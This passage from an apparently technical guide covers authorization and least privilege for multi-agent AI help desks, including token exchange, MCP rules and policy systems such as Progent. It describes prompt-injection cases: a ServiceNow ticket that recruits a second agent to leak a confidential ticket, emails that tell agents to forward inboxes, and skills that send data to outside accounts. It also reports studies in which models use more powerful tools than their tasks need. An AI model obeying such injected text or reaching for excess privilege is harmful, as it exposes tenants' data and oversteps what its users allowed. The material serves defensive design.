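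- Kellman Meghu, a security architect at DeepCove Cybersecurity, told CSO, a magazine for security managers, that the problem was common to MCP servers. He criticized the protocol's long-lived connections, which he considers hard to monitor.
- Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* (2025), from a security vendor, attributed the exposure to "a single line of code".

Asana has confirmed none of these explanations. MCP alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because it leaves access control to the company that builds the server. Without a confirmed cause, we can't tell whether removing a tenant argument or adding row-level security would have prevented the exposure. The incident does show that an agent interface can expose one tenant's data to another for weeks without an attacker or any known model error. Asana has since replaced the beta server with a second version.

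## Giving each agent its own permissions

Limiting every query to one tenant keeps the retailer's billing agent away from the clinic's records, but it doesn't stop that agent from closing the retailer's accounts or emailing its customers. Whether it can do those things depends on whose authority it uses. An agent can use the rights of the person it works for, share an account with other agents, or have its own identity and rights.

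### Three ways to identify an agent

Suppose Dana, a supervisor at the retailer, asks the billing agent to settle a ticket, and the agent refunds $90. Dana is allowed to use six of the 12 tools: read_ticket, read_invoice, search_customers, issue_refund, send_email and close_account. She isn't allowed to add credit notes, which the retailer leaves to its accounts department. The billing agent needs four tools for its job, including add_credit_note.

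| Design | Tools the agent can use for Dana | Who made the refund, according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows Dana's rights | Dana's 6, including send_email and close_account | Dana |
| Uses one service account for all four agents | All 12 | The service account |
| Has its own identity and only the rights it shares with Dana | 3: read_ticket, read_invoice and issue_refund | The billing agent, acting for Dana |

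Letting the agent borrow Dana's permissions is easy to build, and the agent can never do anything that Dana can't. But a malicious ticket could get the billing agent to close accounts, which Dana is allowed to do but the agent never needs to do. If the retailer promotes Dana, the agent gets her new permissions too. When a customer disputes a refund, the log can't show whether Dana or the agent issued it.

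A service account belongs to software instead of a person. It works for every user at any hour, but it has to cover everything any of the four agents does, so it has the same excess permissions as a single policy for the whole product. It also makes the agent a confused deputy, because Dana could ask for a credit note she isn't allowed to issue and the agent could use the account's permissions to create it. If someone stole the account's credential, the company would have to replace it for all four agents at once.

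With the third design, Dana can't get the credit note because she lacks permission for it, and a malicious ticket can't close an account because the billing agent lacks permission to close accounts. The company has to register and maintain an identity for each agent, and some reasonable requests fail. For example, Dana has to ask the account agent, rather than the billing agent, to email the customer about the refund. These drawbacks seem minor with only four agents.

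The strict intersection works here because Dana, unlike a shopper, may issue refunds herself.

### A token for the user and the agent

The third design needs a credential that identifies both Dana and the agent. Most products would build it on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize a program to use another service without giving the program their password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it attaches to each request.

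Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. They distinguish impersonation, in which the service can't tell the program from the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. At the help desk, delegation would work like this:

1. Dana signs in and receives a token that identifies her and the retailer. A field called `may_act` states that the billing agent may act for her.
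2. The program that runs the agent sends Dana's token to the company's authorization server, together with a token that proves the agent's own identity. It asks for the right to issue refunds through the tool gateway.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens, checks the `may_act` field and works out which rights Dana and the agent share.
4. It issues a new token for this purpose only.
5. The gateway checks the new token and then applies the policy layers to the call.

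The new token might contain these fields:

```
{"sub":    "dana",
 "act":    {"sub": "billing-agent"},
 "tenant": "retailer",
 "aud":    "tool-gateway",
 "scope":  "issue_refund",
 "iat":    1791374400,
 "exp":    1791374460}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The audience field, `aud`, identifies the only service that should accept the token. The last two fields give the issue and expiry times in seconds, making the token valid for one minute. The surrounding program handles the tokens, so their contents never reach the model.

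The short lifetime matters because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the retailer dismisses Dana and cancels her login, the agent's token stays valid until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass on the cancellation. With a one-hour token, the agent could keep working for her for most of an hour.

The standard leaves much of the protection to the company. It doesn't require the authorization server to compute an intersection, and it makes the agent's token optional in the request. Without the agent's token, the result is impersonation, not delegation. If a program requests one token for several services, that token carries every requested scope at every requested service. Three scopes at four services make 12 combinations, even if the agent needs only four. The program should therefore request a separate token for each service.

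Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A company can bind a token to the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

### What MCP requires and forbids

MCP's current revision came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were by then downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, so its rules affect a large share of agent products. The main ones for credentials are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

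| Matter | Position in the core specification |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Stating which server a token is for when requesting it | Required |
| Checking that a token was issued for this server | Required |
| Passing the client's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Giving access tokens a short lifetime | Recommended |
| Identifying both user and agent in a token | No rule |
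| Narrowing rights when one agent delegates to another | No rule |

The ban on passing tokens through would apply when the help desk's gateway calls the payment provider to refund Dana's $90. The gateway may not forward the token it received from the agent and must get a separate one from the payment provider's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that forwarding could bypass controls such as rate limits, which may depend on who the token was for. The provider's log might also attribute the request to the wrong party. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one service could use the token at the others.

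The specification doesn't explain how the gateway should show the payment provider that it is acting for Dana. RFC 8693 would be an obvious method, but the specification doesn't list it among its standards. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026), a personal blog post, pointed to an open request for this feature and described every enterprise integration as improvised. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the wider OAuth standards have no consistent way to represent agents acting for users. His proposed remedy is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

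Good rules help only where operators follow them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers that found over 40% offered tools without authentication. The study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### When no user is present

Suppose the retailer wants the billing agent to refund cancelled orders every night at 2 a.m. Nobody is signed in, so there is no user token to exchange and no user layer to intersect with.

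One way around this is for the program to keep acting for Dana. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, when the program has to work after the user has gone. The Agentic AI Foundation expects agents to make long-running and background work more common, and says the July revision of MCP explains how programs can request refresh tokens. This approach is reasonable for finishing a task that Dana started in the afternoon, but it is a poor basis for a permanent schedule. The log would attribute hundreds of refunds to Dana that were made while she was asleep, and the job would either fail when she left the company or continue in her name.

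The nightly job is better run under the agent's own identity. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry security coalition, likewise separates agents that run from start to finish with no active user from those that carry a user's identity into the work. Since Q(u) is missing, the help desk needs something else to limit the job. If it simply left the layer out, the agent would have more power at night than when it works for Dana. A written grant for the job can replace it:

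```
effective = G ∩ T(t) ∩ A(a) ∩ W(w) ∩ S(j)
```

S(j) is the set of calls that a named person has approved for scheduled job j. Here the retailer's head of customer service could allow, until 31 March 2027, refunds of up to $200 on orders that customers cancelled before dispatch. The log would record the billing agent, the job and the version of the grant. Refunds above the limit would wait until the staff arrived.

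No agent should be able to create or edit such a grant. If the billing agent could, an attacker who controlled it for one minute could schedule refunds for every night afterward.

An agent may also find during a task that its token lacks a necessary scope. Under MCP, a program acting for a user should then request a token with more scopes, while one acting on its own behalf may do the same or stop. The nightly job should stop, because nobody is there to judge the request. Even with Dana present, a token's rights tend to grow during a long session, because each new request combines the old scopes with the new ones. The policy check on each call still limits what the agent can do with those rights, and the company can start a new session for each ticket to limit this growth.

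### Passing work to another agent

Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. Each handover is a hop. If authority only ever shrinks, the rights after hop k are:

```
E(0) = G ∩ T(t) ∩ W(w) ∩ Q(u)
E(k) = E(k−1) ∩ A(k) ∩ D(k)
```

When one agent hands part of a job to another, it can limit the receiving agent to the calls that part requires. Suppose a coordinating agent may read Dana's ticket, refund up to $90 on one order and email the customer. It could let the billing agent only issue the refund and read the order's invoice. If the billing agent then asked another agent to check the invoice, it could give that agent permission only to read it.

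This rule is awkward for specialist agents, because an agent usually asks another for help when it lacks the necessary rights. The help desk's account agent and billing agent share only the read_ticket permission. If the account agent were closing an account and asked the billing agent to refund the last order, strict narrowing would prevent the billing agent from issuing the refund.

The coordinating agent starts with every permission its helpers will need. A coordinator for all four agents would need rights to all 12 tools, which would make it the most valuable agent to attack. It could hold some rights only to pass them on, without being able to use them itself, but an attacker could still make it pass them to the wrong agent.

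Alternatively, the account agent can file a request with the help desk, which starts a new job for the billing agent. That job gets its authority from the original user and the workflow, not from the account agent. A malicious ticket could still influence the wording of the request, but the usual conditions on the order, recipient and amount would apply. This suits the help desk better because its agents have distinct roles and no agent has to hold every permission.

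The tenant also needs checking at every hop. Under RFC 8693, a token can record a chain of agents in nested `act` fields, but of these agents, the service may consider only the current one in access decisions. The tenant must therefore be a top-level field in each new token, and the authorization server must copy it from the previous token and refuse any request to change it. If the sub-agent took the tenant from the text of its instructions, a ticket could redirect it to the clinic, just as it could redirect the outside support firm's agent.

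Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge. An invoice-checking agent might receive work for the retailer and the clinic at once. It should use each token only for the job it came with, because if it pooled them, it could read both tenants' invoices while working for either one.

Exchanging tokens over several hops can also extend access past the first token's expiry. If each token lasts an hour and an agent exchanges it just before it expires, the third token in a chain can still be valid almost three hours after the first one was issued. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces.

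### How a ServiceNow ticket recruited a second agent

AppOmni's research on ServiceNow's default settings shows what can happen when one agent hands work to another without also passing on its limits. In tests that AppOmni published in November 2025, Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, used two agents that come with Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. One could read and categorize support tickets. The other could read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent.

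Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. The test then went as follows:

1. The user opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket, which this user had no right to see, into the new one. If the agent couldn't do so itself, it was to find others that could.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorize the new ticket.
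3. The first agent couldn't change records, so the system found the record-management agent and gave it the work.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

In other tests, with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection still on, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an address outside the company.

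The agents could find each other because, by default, the available language models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was discoverable by the rest. The agents also ran by default with the rights of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket.

ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and clarified its documentation, but AppOmni mentions no change to the defaults. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that he was alarmed precisely because "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position is defensible in that customers could change the settings, but AppOmni says agents often end up in the same team without users realizing it, so leaving the defaults in place is a weak form of consent.

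Narrowing permissions at the handover would have stopped this attack, because the first agent had been asked to categorize one ticket, and that task gave it no right to read a second ticket or change either one. Intersecting the agent's rights with the user's would not have stopped it, because the administrator and the record-management agent could both read and change both tickets.

AppOmni recommends putting agents that do separate tasks in separate teams, so that a harmless agent can't reach a powerful one. It also recommends that a person review any tool call that changes records or sends email. Neither measure requires the monitoring product that AppOmni sells.

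### An attempt to measure delegation

*Delegation Without Trust*, a preprint by Dantuluri and Sundi dated 31 August 2026, examines whether an agent can exceed its authority when an attacker controls everything its model writes. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents, and they present LLM Shield in the paper as a practical version of their design.

They tested four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. In their first, simple system, the agents passed around one powerful credential and the model decided whether each action was allowed. It failed against all four threats, as expected of a system with no outside control.

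Their review of existing tools is more informative. They ran LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a script in place of the model, and read the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricted tool calls or delegation by default. None claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to add those checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi report that an audit by another researcher reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

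They assessed MCP by reading its specification and found partial protection. Its audience checks stop an agent from reusing a token at another server, but nothing requires authority to narrow as it passes from one agent to another. Some of their other ratings are unreliable. Two of their tables conflict on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit records. In both tables, they also give MCP full credit for short-lived tokens, which the specification only recommends.

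For their own design, they wrote about 160 lines of Python that act as a broker between agents and tools. At each hop, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks every call without consulting a model. These were the main results:

| Test | Simple system | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, in 2,000 invented scenarios | 8,100 of 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
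| Direct attacks on the broker's design | Not tested | 11 of 11 blocked |
| Random or altered tokens accepted | Not tested | 0 of 200,000 |
| Time per decision | Not given | About 2.6 microseconds |

The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of both the environment and each task. They say the ratio matters less than the pattern. With the broker, the actions a sub-agent can take depend on its task and don't increase as the product grows, whereas a shared credential gives access to every action that anyone adds. This difference follows from the design and would exist without the experiment.

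For the confused deputy, "blocked" also means only that the broker can stop misuse that exceeds the agent's permissions. If instructions in a ticket lead the billing agent to issue a $90 refund that its token allows, no permission check will detect a problem.

The design also relies on knowing which agent is calling. In a further test, an attacker who could present another agent's identity could use that agent's stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design. They haven't released the code, none of the tests used a live model, and the timing comes from a laptop with no network involved. The paper is a useful demonstration that the parts fit together, but it isn't evidence of how a broker performs in a real product.

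### Answering in a shared channel

When an agent answers in a chat channel, everyone in the channel can read the answer, not just the person who asked. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells an OpenID Foundation scenario in which a CFO adds an agent to a Slack channel and lets it use the CFO's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent is allowed to open the salary files, so it answers, and the whole channel learns what the CEO earns.

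Using the analyst's rights instead would fix only part of this. If the finance chief asked the same question in the channel, the analyst would still see the answer. Kolhe therefore recommends limiting what the agent retrieves to records that every reader may see:

```
Visible(c) = ⋂ Read(r)     over every reader r of channel c
```

OAuth can't do this by itself, because its "audience" is the service that receives a token, not the people who read the reply. Kolhe wants the restriction to apply before the agent fetches anything, because a model that has already read the salaries might reveal them in a summary that a later filter doesn't recognize.

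This rule prevents the leak but can leave very little that the agent is allowed to share. If 20 people read a channel and each has an independent 90% chance of being allowed to see a given record, the chance that all of them are allowed to see it is only 12%. Real permissions overlap more than that, since colleagues on the same team usually have similar access. But one guest with almost no rights is enough to keep the agent from sharing almost anything in the channel. If employees of the clinic and the retailer shared a channel, the agent couldn't mention any customer there.

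Channel membership can also change. A contractor who joins on Friday may be able to read what the agent wrote on Monday, when everyone in the channel was entitled to see it. The product would have to hide old answers from new members or keep sensitive material out of channels that people can join later.

The simplest solution for the help desk is for the agent to post only what everyone in the channel may see and send the rest privately to the person who asked. The agent could also post a link to the record, so that each reader's rights are checked when they open it. When it takes an action, the agent should use the rights of the person who made the request, so that a junior employee can't issue refunds with Dana's authority just because Dana added the agent to the channel.

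Kolhe leads product strategy for agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and offers no measurements for the claim that software can compute these intersections in milliseconds. The four security flaws Kolhe cites also don't match the salary scenario well. In three, data went to a destination an attacker controlled. The fourth, the ServiceNow flaw with the shared secret, let an attacker pose as a user. None involved colleagues reading information they shouldn't have seen in a channel, so checking channel members' permissions would not have addressed them. The salary scenario is still plausible, because it requires no attacker or software fault.

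## Limiting permissions to the workflow at hand

The retailer's billing agent is allowed to use four tools, but most tickets need fewer. When a customer has lost an invoice, the agent only has to read one ticket and one invoice. Because its standing permissions cover its whole job, it can also issue refunds and credit notes and read the invoices of all 5,000 of the retailer's customers while it handles that ticket.

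The same action can be proper for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studied this in agent skills, packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill recorded how long its user had worked without interruption. When the user asked for last week's graph, the skill's instructions also directed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history.

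One study counts an action as excessive if the request gives no authority for it, or if the task still succeeds without it. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (about 10%) contained at least one such action. That count is an estimate, because the study's detector made some mistakes on a hand-labelled sample of 200 skills.

An engineer at the help desk could use their test by removing one tool from a workflow, replaying old tickets and checking whether the agent still finishes them. If it does, the tool probably doesn't belong in that workflow, unless the old tickets omit a rare case that needs it.

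### Fixed permissions for each step

A workflow policy is fixed if people write it before the work starts and the model can't change it. It can allow different tools at each step and tie their arguments to the case in hand:

```
allowed now = effective(t, a, w, u) ∩ K(s) ∩ B(c)
```

K(s) is the set of calls that step s needs, and B(c) is the set of calls whose arguments belong to case c. Both can only remove calls that the other layers allow. For the customer who returned the $150 coat, the retailer's refund workflow would look like this:

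| Step | Tool | Permitted arguments | The next step begins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the complaint | read_ticket | Ticket T-2207 | The tool returns the ticket |
| 2. Check the purchase | read_invoice | Invoices of the customer on T-2207 | The agent selects one order whose invoice it has read |
| 3. Return the money | issue_refund | That order, the original card, and no more than the amount still refundable | The payment provider confirms the refund |
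| 4. Tell the customer | None | None | The help desk sends a standard message and closes the job |

The program that runs the agent moves the job forward based on the results of the calls. It must not rely on the model's statement that a step is complete. The ticket number and the customer come from the job record, so hidden text in the ticket can't substitute another ticket or customer.

The order of the steps also provides some protection. A malicious ticket can't trigger a refund before the agent has read an invoice. After the refund succeeds, the job no longer has access to the refund tool, so a later instruction can't trigger a second refund. The workflow never includes add_credit_note, so the agent can't use it to get around the refund limit.

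Permissions should end when the job closes or fails, or after a set period without activity. The authorization server has to refuse new tokens for a closed job, because otherwise the program could keep exchanging each short-lived token for a new one. If a refund has to wait overnight for a person's approval, the help desk can suspend the job and issue new permissions after the decision.

When a refund call times out, the money may or may not have moved, so the job should stay at step 3. Any retry should carry the same reference number so that the payment provider pays only once.

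*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests limits of this kind. For each task, the researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, which the model could not write or extend. A service checked every request against the list and returned any refusal to the agent so that it could try to recover. One version also tied each token to a cryptographic key. That version passed all eight planned checks, including one using a stolen token without its key and one attempting to go beyond the permitted action. The researchers present these as checks on the implementation, so they do not show how well such lists would fit real tasks.

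Some developers already work this way. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports on 35 developers of agent products. Eight limited which tools their agents could use or how, and nine controlled access to data and tools. One had replaced a freely planning agent with a "predefined workflow".

One weak point of fixed workflows is that something has to choose which one to run. At the help desk, the triage agent chooses after reading the ticket, so an attacker could word a simple question so that it ends up in the refund workflow. The limits on arguments would still confine the agent to the attacker's own orders.

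Second, real cases don't always fit the steps. If a husband bought the coat and his wife writes in about it, the rule that the order must belong to the customer on the ticket blocks the refund. The job should then go to the retailer's staff. Loosening the rule for everyone would let strangers claim each other's refunds.

### How Progent writes a policy for each task

Some requests don't belong to any workflow. For example, Dana, the retailer's supervisor, might ask an agent to find every customer who paid twice during last night's outage. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) proposes having a language model write a policy for each such task and ordinary software enforce it.

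A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern:

```
allow issue_refund when order = "O-5531" and amount <= 150
```

Progent lets forbid rules override allow rules, as Cedar does, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives an error explaining the refusal and can try another way to finish the task. A rule can also end the run or refer the call to the user.

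The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which an attacker may have written. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that the policy might need to change.

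An SMT solver then compares the two policies. This is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not:

```
A(P) = every call that policy P allows

narrowing:  A(new) ⊆ A(old)
expansion:  any other change
```

A change that removes ten permissions and adds one is therefore an expansion. Narrowings take effect immediately, and expansions need approval. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

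| What the agent learns | Change to the policy | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The first policy allows only a search for that email | None |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account | Add reading emails, looking up the account and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| The name of the user's Slack account | Allow posts to that account only | Narrowing |
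| One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | Add sending email, if the instruction deceives the model | Expansion |

The solver can't decide every policy change on its own. The changes in the second and fourth rows both expand the policy because of something the agent read in an email, but only the one in the second row serves the user's request. Someone still has to tell them apart. Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has deceived the model that writes the policy.

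### Results under different approval settings

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The researchers used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. When the agents used other models, the completion rate stayed level or fell slightly. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before the work began interfered more with useful work and stopped fewer attacks, because it couldn't restrict a tool's arguments.

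These headline results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, which was meant to represent a careless user. Shi and colleagues also compared it on AgentDojo with three other settings:

| Setting | What happens to changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
| Deny expansions | Only narrowings take effect | Slightly fewer than with automatic approval |
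| Approve expansions | All changes take effect | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy provided most of the protection by itself, probably because many benchmark requests state their goal clearly. Approving every change gave better security than allowing none, because most changes tighten the policy. It also let the agents complete more tasks. The human reviewer's 0% assumes that the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or accept an attacker's address. Real reviewers are less consistent, especially when they see many requests.

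Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, but one job can involve several updates. If each job had five, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of jobs (1 − 0.94⁵) would interrupt someone at least once.

### What Progent's guarantee leaves open

The solver compares each new policy with the one before it, so it can't detect that the first policy was too broad. If the first draft lets the billing agent refund any order, every later policy that does the same counts as a narrowing. An approved expansion has the same effect, because it becomes the new baseline.

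Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That holds for Dana's request but not for a ticket from one of the retailer's customers, who could be an attacker. If the help desk treated the ticket as the request, an attacker's text would shape the first policy before the solver had anything to compare it with. The help desk would instead have to draft the policy from the workflow or from an employee's instruction, and treat the ticket as outside data.

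Progent cannot prevent harm through calls that the task legitimately needs. For example, Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They removed two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests, both of which steered a travel agent towards a different hotel. At the retailer, a customer who falsely says that a parcel arrived empty could get a refund that satisfies every rule. Ten refunds, each permitted on its own, could also add up to more than a sensible total. Progent also does not cover false statements in the agent's written answers.

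Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Manual rules that included this knowledge reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

If a company adds permanent rules to Progent, Progent applies them first and consults the task's policy only when they neither allow nor forbid a call. If a permanent rule allows refunds up to $5,000, a task policy that omits refunds can't block them. The help desk would again have to write its ceiling as a forbid rule.

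### PAuth and AgenTRIM

A Progent rule might let the billing agent refund up to $150 when the correct amount is $40. PAuth, which Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, developed, aims to allow only the exact call that a task implies. Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of a credit card balance at one bank from an account at another, provided the balance is over $1,000:

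1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short piece of restricted code. Ordinary software extracts from it the call that the bank should expect, including how to calculate the amount.
3. The card company returns a balance of $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter it.
4. The paying bank verifies the signature, calculates a quarter of $1,200 and accepts a payment of $300 to the card. If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to someone else, the bank asks the user.

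In tests, PAuth accepted the calls for all 100 legitimate tasks. It stopped all 634 altered or unauthorized calls and asked the user to decide, so a careless user could still approve a bad call.

The design relies heavily on the user to state the task unambiguously and review the text carefully, and on each server's model to translate it correctly. Four models made no errors on the AgentDojo cases, but Sharma, Jiang and colleagues accept that harder tasks may produce some. They expect most errors to result in extra questions for the user, because PAuth refuses whatever it can't match.

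PAuth suits a refund whose amount comes from an order. It is less useful when the next action depends on free text, such as a customer's explanation of what went wrong. For instance, if an address must come from a text file, no server can calculate the expected value. Either the agent must look up the address first and have the user confirm a revised task, or the user must approve the call. At the help desk, staff would then have to confirm or approve steps in many routine tickets.

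AgenTRIM, which Betser and colleagues proposed in 2026, restricts which tools an agent can see at each step, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). This restriction resembles the "Tool" column of the refund workflow. Limiting tools alone would keep the billing agent from closing an account, but other checks would have to control the size and recipient of a refund.

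### When agents choose the more powerful tool

Limiting permissions at each step matters more if agents tend to use whatever power they have. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a June 2026 study, measured this tendency in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were enough. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and the agent had up to five turns.

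Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios when they still had an ordinary one left to try. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These rates include the effect of the deliberate errors, so they don't show how often agents chose the powerful tool first. GPT-5.2 chose it first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35.

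Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using more powerful tools than it needed. The training cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing a tool no more powerful than the task requires seem to be separate skills.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models in October 2026 and found that the original measure misses some unnecessary use of powerful tools. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, the measure ignores its use of a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. On this measure, the model Kimi K2.5 failed in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Some rates also differed between the studies, with Llama-3.1-8B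 scoring 12.9% in the repeat and 55.9% in the original, so the exact figures depend heavily on the set-up.

Most of this behaviour was a reaction to tool errors. When every tool worked the first time, two of the smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only about 6% and 8% of scenarios. The help desk could have its own software retry a failed read before telling the model about the error. A fixed workflow is a stronger safeguard, because the model can't choose a powerful tool that the current step doesn't allow.

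### Making privilege a cost in the agent's plan

Another approach is to tell the agent how much power each option involves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes lending permissions to agents. An agent starts with a small set and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each loan expires automatically, and the agent can return it early.

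Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills over time. In their example, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The cost per minute is:

```
cost per minute = s × (sum of h × weight over all borrowed permissions)

s = 1 / (1 − share of a forbidden combination already held)
```

The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The main forbidden combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. Holding one of the three sets s to 1.5, and holding two sets it to 3. The system refuses the third regardless of the budget. Returning a permission doesn't lift this restriction, because what the agent has read stays in its context for the rest of the session.

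They illustrate the budget with a coding agent that has to repair a failed build. The agent borrows read access for 12 minutes and write access for the last six, which uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a second example, hidden instructions lead the agent to request one private code repository after another. It gets access to eight before the next would exceed its remaining budget, and the ban on combining certain permissions stops it from publishing any of them. The budget limits how much access the agent can hold and for how long, but they point out that a disclosure can take only seconds.

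The retailer's account agent reads tickets from strangers, looks up customer records and emails replies, so the rule against combining all three would block its ordinary work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that their rule can block legitimate work. They suggest allowing exceptions that the owner approves, or having a trusted process pass cleaned data to a new session. The retailer could let the agent choose among standard replies and have separate software send them.

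The proposal comes with a small simulation, whose settings they chose for illustration, and no test of a working system. The October experiment does test one part of the idea, which is whether models respond to visible costs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a note to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10", and compared this with an instruction to use the least powerful suitable tool. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that gained most in safe completions, were as follows:

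| Information given to the model | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, because the agent tried more ordinary tools before giving up on them. The instruction helped this model more, perhaps because it included advice to retry. Notes in the same format about response times didn't reduce the problem on any of the eight models, so the content of the cost notes mattered.

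GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both. None of the tests included a budget that could run out or costs that changed with what the agent already held, so the central part of the proposal remains untested. The help desk could try cost notes with little effort, but the enforcement point still has to block what the agent must never do.

### Fixed or generated policies for repeated work

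Fixed policies work better for the help desk's routine work. Ten workflows with about four steps each need about 40 step policies, which all 200 tenants can share, with each tenant's rules applied on top. A person can read all of them and test them against old tickets. If each tenant handled 100 tickets a day, Progent would draft 20,000 initial policies daily, and nobody could review them all. If the model made 1% of them too broad, 200 jobs a day would run with excess permissions.

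Generating policies also takes time because it requires model calls that a fixed policy doesn't. For a refund with three tool calls, Progent needs one model call to draft the first policy, three to decide whether to update it and up to three more to write the updates.

The main drawback of fixed policies is the work of writing them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that this approach requires comprehensive policies, and that errors in them can create security holes or stop the product from working. An error in the refund workflow's policy would affect every tenant that uses the workflow, but it would be the same error each time, so an engineer could correct it once.

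Generated policies make more sense for unusual requests from signed-in staff, such as Dana's search for double charges. Writing a workflow for a request that may never recur would be wasteful, and the agent's standing permissions are too broad. The help desk could let a model draft the policy within the existing ceilings and automatically reject any expansion. Some of these jobs would fail, and Dana would have to rephrase her request or do part of the work herself. If she made the same request every month, an engineer could correct a generated policy and save it as an eleventh workflow.

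## Risk tiers and human approval

A workflow can allow a refund that somebody should still look at before the money moves. The risk tier decides when that is necessary.

### How a call gets its tier

Five questions cover most of what matters at the help desk:

- Can the tenant undo it? An employee can change a ticket's priority back in seconds, but nobody can recall an email.
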